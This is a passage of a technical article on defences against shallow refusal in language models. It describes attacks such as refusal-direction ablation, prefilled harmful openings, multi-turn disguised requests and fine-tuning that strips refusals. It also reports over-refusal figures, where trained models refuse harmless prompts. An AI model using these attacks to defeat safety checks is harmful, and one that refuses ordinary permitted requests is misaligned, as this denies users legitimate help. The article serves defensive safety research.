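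The second test varied the first token directly. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with a reply starting with "I" and, keeping the model and prompts the same, paired them with short refusals that had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. More varied first tokens increased the stable rank of the gradients in layers 7 to 15. The increase soon levelled off at the last layer but was larger in earlier layers. Across nine settings, the stable rank at layer 7 was 1.93 to 2.47 times that at layer 15, with an average of 2.27.

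Varied targets produce varied gradients at the last layer because the target appears in the formula. The more useful result is that the gradients remain varied in the middle layers. How varied they remain is hard to predict from the data alone, since the stable rank at layer 7 ranged from 0.50 to 1.94 times that of the first tokens. A single matrix fitted to all 80 examples only partly reproduced the mapping from last-layer gradients to those at layer 7, with an error of 59% relative to the size of the layer 7 gradients.

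The doubling also applies only to gradients. A third test varied the number of distinct first tokens in the example refusals by using different prompts for each setting. The gradients again had about twice the stable rank at layer 7 as at layer 15 (2.16 times on average), but for the measured activation changes the ratio was 0.83, so these were slightly more concentrated at layer 7 than at layer 15.

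In this test, prompts with more varied example refusals also had more varied activations, and ablating one direction had less effect on them. Labunets interprets this as support for linking varied stems to robustness. However, the model's own refusals of these prompts still opened in fairly uniform ways, so the extra variety in activations may have come from the prompts.

For the last comparison, Labunets tested OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from successive training stages on 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench. The base model rarely refused, and ablating the direction between its harmful and harmless prompts had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly every prompt, and ablation removed some of these refusals. Ablation removed considerably more after DPO and the later reinforcement learning, although the direction stayed almost the same from SFT onward.

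This agrees with the results for Olmo 3, where SFT accounted for nearly all of the drop in unsafe answers. But the base model rarely refuses, so ablation had few refusals to remove and could hardly have revealed a working refusal direction. Adding the direction to see whether it causes refusals would have been more informative. The saved copies also differ in their data, training objective and number of updates, so the comparison can't show why ablation became more effective after SFT.

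All of these measurements come from one model with about a billion parameters and from small sets of English prompts. They use the finished model or its saved copies, so they reconstruct what the original updates may have looked like. The calculation covers only supervised training on the first token, one example at a time, and leaves out the ordinary examples that make up most of a real training batch. Labunets also computed each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test it, so ablation might be less effective on new prompts.

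## Changing training so that refusals depend less on their first words

If a shared first token helps concentrate refusal in one direction, training on refusals with many different first tokens should spread it across more directions. Labunets tested this prediction by fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Other researchers have dropped the refusal phrase, taught models to refuse partway through a reply, or had them assess the request first. These remedies address different weaknesses, and several either make the model refuse more harmless requests or were not tested for this effect.

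### Varied refusal stems

Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the model initially did not refuse, with refusals. All five versions of the training set used the same questions, but the refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, spread as evenly as possible. The stable rank of the first tokens therefore ranged from 1 to 13.3.

The five models learned to refuse at different speeds, so comparing them after the same number of updates would have mixed the effect of variety with how much each model had learned. Labunets therefore took each model's first saved copy that refused at least 60% of the questions, ablated that copy's refusal direction at layer 8, and measured the refusal rate again.

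Models trained on more varied first tokens had more varied activations, especially in the middle and later layers, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. Labunets also followed two of the models throughout training. In both, ablation lowered the refusal rate most during a short period of training. At its largest, the drop was 55 percentage points in the model with 8 first tokens and 37.5 points in the one with 16. If these rates cover the 40 questions, the drops equal 22 and 15 refusals, and a gap of seven between two training runs could be due to chance. The trend across all five models is therefore better evidence.

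The experiment started from a model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the new refusals may have reused its existing refusal direction. Training a base model on varied stems from the beginning could give a different result. Labunets also did not test removing several directions at once, the obvious way to attack a model whose refusals no longer depend on a single direction. Such an attack would have to work on new prompts and leave the model's other abilities intact. Labunets writes that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

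### Why the safest model in one comparison was also the most uniform

A 2024 comparison of nine models seems to show the opposite. Li, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus had the most uniform openings, with three phrases covering 93% of its replies, and also the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts (94.5%). They conclude that uniform refusals can make a model more secure.

In the published figures for all nine models, the share of replies covered by the top three phrases correlates only weakly with the refusal rate, at about 0.22. Without Claude, the correlation is −0.18. GPT-3.5, for example, refused more of the prompts than Vicuna-7B (93.7% against 84.7%), although its top three phrases covered a smaller share of its replies (72% against 83%).

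The measure is also higher for models that refuse often, because it counts the phrases as a share of all replies. Llama-3-70B's top three phrases opened 73% of its replies but up to 89% of its refusals. Dividing by refusals instead changes the correlation across the nine models to about −0.17. With so few models, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero.

Li, Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that made refusals more uniform. They took 50 safe replies from each of three models, rewrote them to begin with a single phrase, and trained each model on its own rewritten replies. In a separate run, they trained each model on 50 of Claude's replies. The table shows the refusal rates on the harmful prompts.

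| Model | Before | "I'm sorry" | "As an AI language model" | "I apologize" | Claude's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.7% | 88.4% | 86.7% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 87.7% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 85.5% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 91.0% | 92.8% |

Training on a single phrase increased the refusal rate in eight of nine cases. But the experiment had no control group trained on the same replies with their original wording, so extra practice at refusing could alone explain the increase. Training on Claude's replies helped more, but those replies differed from the models' own in content as well as in their openings. The researchers didn't test harmless prompts, so some of the gain could be over-refusal.

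Even a strong correlation would be compatible with Labunets' result, because Li, Liu and colleagues counted refusals of plain requests, while Labunets counted the refusals that remained after an attack on the model's activations. A model could answer every harmful request with "I apologize" and still lose all those refusals when someone removes one direction from its activations.

Comparing models from different companies also makes it hard to separate the effect of wording from the effects of everything else the companies did. A developer that trains a model longer on refusals may get both a higher refusal rate and more uniform openings, even if uniformity contributes nothing to safety. Labunets avoided this problem by keeping the original model and the questions the same. Outsiders can't run the ablation test on Claude 3 Opus because Anthropic has not released its weights.

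### Reasons without a stock phrase

Developers can also remove the refusal phrase from the training examples and keep only the reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts paired with refusals. A larger model rewrote the refusals in several forms, changing as little else as possible. After training on reasons alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about blowing up a house by warning that this is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it could not help. It also explained how to blow up a balloon, which the version trained on refusal phrases declined to do.

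The table shows how the form of the training refusals affected Llama-3.1-8B. A good result is high in the first column and low in the second.

| Refusals in the training data | Answers to harmless XSTest prompts | Answers to harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-style phrase, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| Phrase only | 48% | 2% |
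| One of 15 varied phrases, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons, then phrase | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Using 15 varied phrases gained 16 points on XSTest, half the gain from dropping the refusal phrase. Varying the phrases did not increase the share of harmful requests that the model answered, but dropping the phrase raised that share from 2% to 6%. Moving the phrase to the end gained 21 points, and the user would still see a clear refusal.

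"Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with refusing, yet when it opened all the refusals in the training data, the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. Any fixed opening that the safety examples share may have this effect, because the model can learn to start with it whenever a request contains an alarming word, and in training that opening is always followed by a reason not to help.

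First-token probabilities fit this explanation. Models trained with the refusal phrase had lower first-token entropy than those trained on reasons alone, both for harmful prompts and for harmless ones that sound harmful. Their probabilities were therefore more concentrated on a few openings, even when they should have answered. The researchers also tested which words in the prompt affected this entropy. For 79 harmless XSTest prompts, they judged by hand whether these words were relevant to the meaning of the request. The words were relevant for 98.7% of prompts in the model trained on reasons alone, but for only 8.8% in the model trained with the phrase, which was influenced by risky-sounding words in 60.8% of cases.

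In a further test, the researchers added the refusal phrase only to training examples that contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The model trained with the phrase on "shoot" examples answered 72% of harmless prompts containing that word, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. Models trained with the phrase on a different word still answered 88–90% of these prompts. This is good evidence that a model can link the phrase to a single word, but the effect was less specific for "money". The answer rate for harmless prompts about money fell from 60% to 36% when the phrase accompanied that word in training, and to 42% when it accompanied any of the other four words.

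Models trained on reasons alone resisted disguised requests about as well as models trained with the phrase. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 20% of prompts after training on reasons alone and to 21% after training with the phrase. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 15% and 16%. Average scores on general tasks differed by less than one point in both models, but with reasons alone, Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU was almost six points lower and Mistral's was more than four points higher.

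The benefit also appeared without any training. When the researchers put example refusals in the base Llama model's prompt, it answered 81% of harmless XSTest prompts if the examples gave only reasons and 52% if they also contained the phrase.

Based on these results, reason-only refusals are a good remedy for over-refusal, especially when the reason names the action the user asked about. The results don't show that a model trained this way could recover from a harmful opening or keep refusing after someone removes its refusal direction. String matching would also miss many of its refusals, so developers using this method need a judge model.

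### Training a model to turn back

Changing how refusals begin does not teach a model what to do once it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues proposed training on examples of recovery. Each example contains a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. Training treats the harmful beginning as given and computes the loss only on the refusal:

loss = −ln P(refusal | request, beginning of a harmful answer)

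Ordinary refusal training makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer, but the model in the earlier example still completed 80% of the harmful answers that someone else started for it. Recovery training makes a model less likely to complete such answers. If it lowered the rate from 80% to 5%, a person who supplied the opening would rarely get the full answer.

Training examples can cover only some of the ways a reply might go wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, write that recovery training is less effective against unanticipated attacks. They combine recovery training with a method that interferes with refusal inside the network, which they call DeepRefusal.

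### Training with the refusal direction removed

DeepRefusal first computes a model's refusal direction in the usual way. The model then trains on refusals while the software removes that direction from randomly chosen layers and token positions. For an activation *h* and a refusal direction *r* of length 1, the changed activation is

*h*′ = *h* − *q* × *m* × (*r* · *h*) *r*

Here *q* is 1 if the software has selected the layer, *m* is 1 if it has selected the token position, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose *h* is (3, 1) and *r* is (1, 0). If *q* and *m* are both 1, the activation becomes (0, 1). Otherwise it stays the same. If *q* and *m* are each independently 1 half of the time, the software changes a quarter of the activations.

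During this training, the model often has to refuse without its usual signal. It can do so by using other information or by restoring the direction in a later layer that the software did not modify. The difference matters because an attacker who removes the direction from every layer would defeat a model that had learned only to restore it.

Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success rates by about 95% in tests with four model families and six attacks, including prefilling and removal of the refusal direction. A reduction of that size would bring a rate of 60% down to 3%. They also report little loss of general ability. But an overall figure can hide large differences between attacks, and repeatedly training a model to refuse could make it overcautious with harmless requests that sound harmful.

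The researchers kept the refusal direction fixed throughout training because it was unstable when they recomputed it along the way. The finished model could therefore rely on a different direction from the one it trained without. Anyone testing such a model should recompute the direction from its new activations.

DeepRefusal and varied stems address the same weakness. Varied stems change the training examples and need no access to activations during training, but the evidence for them comes from one small model and 40 chemistry questions. DeepRefusal needs a refusal direction that already works well, but Xie and colleagues tested it on more models and more kinds of attack.

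### Keeping track of harmful intent

A model might continue a harmful answer because the answer's opening hides the purpose of the request. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, tested this idea on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each request, and it separated the two groups with more than 98% accuracy. When the probe was applied after an agreeable opening, its accuracy fell to little better than chance.

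Zhou and colleagues conclude that the opening overwrites the model's representation of harmful intent. But the probe may have failed because activations change as the model writes, leaving information about harm in a form that a probe trained at the end of the request cannot detect. Training a new probe at each position would show whether the information had disappeared.

Their remedy has two stages. They first train a small network, which they call an intent probe, to turn activations into vectors that stay similar when the same request appears in different forms, such as alone or with part of a harmful answer. They then have the language model continue from harmful beginnings and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that turn away. Each new token receives a penalty based on how similar its vector is to that of the original request:

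penalty for a token = max(0, similarity − threshold)

The total penalty is the sum of the penalties on all tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a harmful answer of 100 tokens has a similarity of 0.8. Each token would add 0.5, for a total penalty of 50. If the similarity dropped below 0.3 after ten tokens because the model had begun to refuse, the total would be only 5. A separate reward for general quality discourages empty or meaningless replies.

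Zhou and colleagues want the model's activations to indicate that the request was harmful whether the reply begins with an agreement or a refusal. But if that signal persisted through a refusal, the method would penalize the model for refusing too, because the penalty disappears only if the vector stops resembling the harmful request. The reward may therefore work for another reason, for example because the vector also reflects what the model is currently writing.

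The method worked well against prefilled openings and less well against an attack that disguises the request. The table compares attack success rates on AdvBench for versions trained with ordinary safety training and with the new method.

| Model | Prefilled opening, before | After | Disguised request, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 27.1% | 0% | 80.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.2% | 0% | 96.4% | 24.5% |
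| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.6% | 0% | 93.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 11.4% | 0% | 74.6% | 25.4% |

The models were trained on prefilled openings, so these zeros show protection against a kind of attack they had already seen. The earlier figures for the disguised requests come from other papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the improvement. An existing method, progressive self-reflection, had already reduced the success rate of prefilling to between 0% and 1.9% in the three newer models.

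Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later fine-tuning could remove the refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 88.9% of cases. The rate was 4.6% with an earlier method by Qi and colleagues, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens, and 1.8% with the new method. When the harmful examples contained a hidden trigger, the rates with that trigger present were 90.9%, 10.9% and 6.5%, in the same order.

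Scores for maths, coding and truthfulness stayed within about four points of their original values. None of these tests measures over-refusal, and a model penalised for staying close to a harmful topic could also become reluctant to discuss that topic when it is safe to do so.

### Assessing the request before answering

*ShallowDefend* keeps safety concentrated near the start of the reply but replaces the refusal stem with an explicit decision. On every turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a label, either "comply" or "refuse", and finally the reply.

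The researchers trained the model on conversations they knew to be harmful or harmless. In the simplest version, a program gives a reward if the label in the last turn is correct and the model has written a reply after it. The program does not evaluate the reply's content, so training requires no judge model. This works only if the reply is consistent with the label, which the researchers checked separately.

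They tested the trained models on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. The next table compares the original models with those trained on the simple reward.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
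| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal on XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Safety improved greatly, but attacks written by people still often succeeded. The researchers report "somewhat higher over-refusal", which understates the increase. The rate on XSTest doubled for Llama and more than tripled for Qwen, and both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. The assessment also makes every reply longer, even to ordinary questions.

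Asking the untrained models to use the same format raised their average safety only to 66.3% and 71.8%, so training accounts for most of the gain. In versions trained with a judge model, leaving out the decision line reduced safety far more than leaving out the assessment. Without the decision line, Llama was less safe against human attackers than the original model.

The researchers then replaced the model's own decision with one they chose, and this changed its replies. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models' replies completely safe. Wrongly forcing "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer.

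The researchers tested the limits of this protection by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer after a forced "refuse". A few tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model resisted short openings but became less safe as they got longer, while the trained Qwen model was only slightly safer than the untrained one. The threat model of *ShallowDefend* assumes that attackers can write only the user's messages, not part of the model's reply. That assumption does not hold for open-weight models, which would still need recovery training.

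Random sampling was less of a problem. The researchers drew 12 replies to each of 104 harmful requests, using a range of sampling settings. The trained models' decisions almost never changed to "comply". When the untrained Llama model's decision did, about two thirds of the replies were harmful.

### Training for safe content

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 Thinking, targets the content of the reply, while the other remedies still teach a model to choose between refusing and complying. Under this training, a reply gets no extra reward for opening with "I cannot". Someone who asks how a poison works might get an explanation of its effects and treatment, without instructions for making it.

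Training models to give partial answers could reduce both over-refusal and dependence on refusal stems, but it makes safety harder to measure. Any sentence of a partial answer could contain dangerous detail, so checking the first few tokens is not enough. A judge has to assess how much the whole reply would help someone cause harm. If the judge also provides the reward, its mistakes can affect what the model learns.

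*ShallowDefend* takes a smaller step in this direction with a second version in which the model can also choose "safe-redirect", steering the user towards something harmless, and a judge model scores the reply. With Qwen3-8B, this version had less over-refusal on XSTest than the two-label version (16.8% versus 26.4%) but gave fewer safe replies (87.6% versus 93.4%). With Llama-3.1-8B, it gave slightly more safe replies (92.9% versus 90.4%) and had almost the same over-refusal. The versions differ in both their labels and their rewards, so these results do not isolate the effect of the third option.

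That option also affects how to interpret repeated sampling. In the versions of Qwen with three labels, 20–30% of sampled decisions differed from the model's most likely one. Every change was between "refuse" and "safe-redirect", and no reply was harmful. A test that counted only explicit refusals would have recorded a serious loss of safety.

### Choosing a remedy and testing it again

A developer should choose a remedy based on the test that the model failed, because fixing one weakness may leave another unchanged. The retest should include a copy of the model trained for just as long on the original examples, since extra safety training alone can change refusal rates. The developer should also repeat the tests that the model passed before.

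| Failed test | Remedy to try first | Main cost or gap in the evidence | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful | Train on reasons that name the requested action, or put the refusal phrase after the reasons | Slightly more answers to harmful requests | New harmless and harmful prompts, with a judge that does not rely on refusal phrases |
| Removing one direction stops most refusals | Train with the direction randomly removed, and vary the refusal stems | The test of varied stems used one small model | Compute a new direction on separate prompts, then remove one and several directions |
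| The model continues a harmful opening | Recovery training, alone or with an intent probe | Possible over-refusal, and weaker protection against unfamiliar attacks | Openings of different lengths and styles from those in training, plus a neutral opening |
| Harmful requests succeed when spread over several messages | An assessment and a decision before each reply | Much more over-refusal, and longer replies | Conversations written by people, including harmless ones on sensitive topics |
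| Some random samples turn into harmful answers | An explicit decision before the reply | Tests cover two models of 8 billion parameters | At least ten samples per prompt, with safe redirections counted separately |
| A one-letter format suppresses refusals | No tested remedy; an assessment before the letter may help | The format may leave no room for an assessment | The same questions in open form, with options, and with the letter instruction |
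| Later fine-tuning removes refusals | Limit changes to the first tokens, or train with an intent probe | Fine-tuning tests of the intent-probe method cover only Llama-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tune a copy on harmless data and another on harmful data, then repeat all safety tests |
| The model refuses a whole request when part of it is safe to answer | Safe-completion training | Harm is harder to judge in partial answers | Have people rate both the usefulness and the danger of complete replies |
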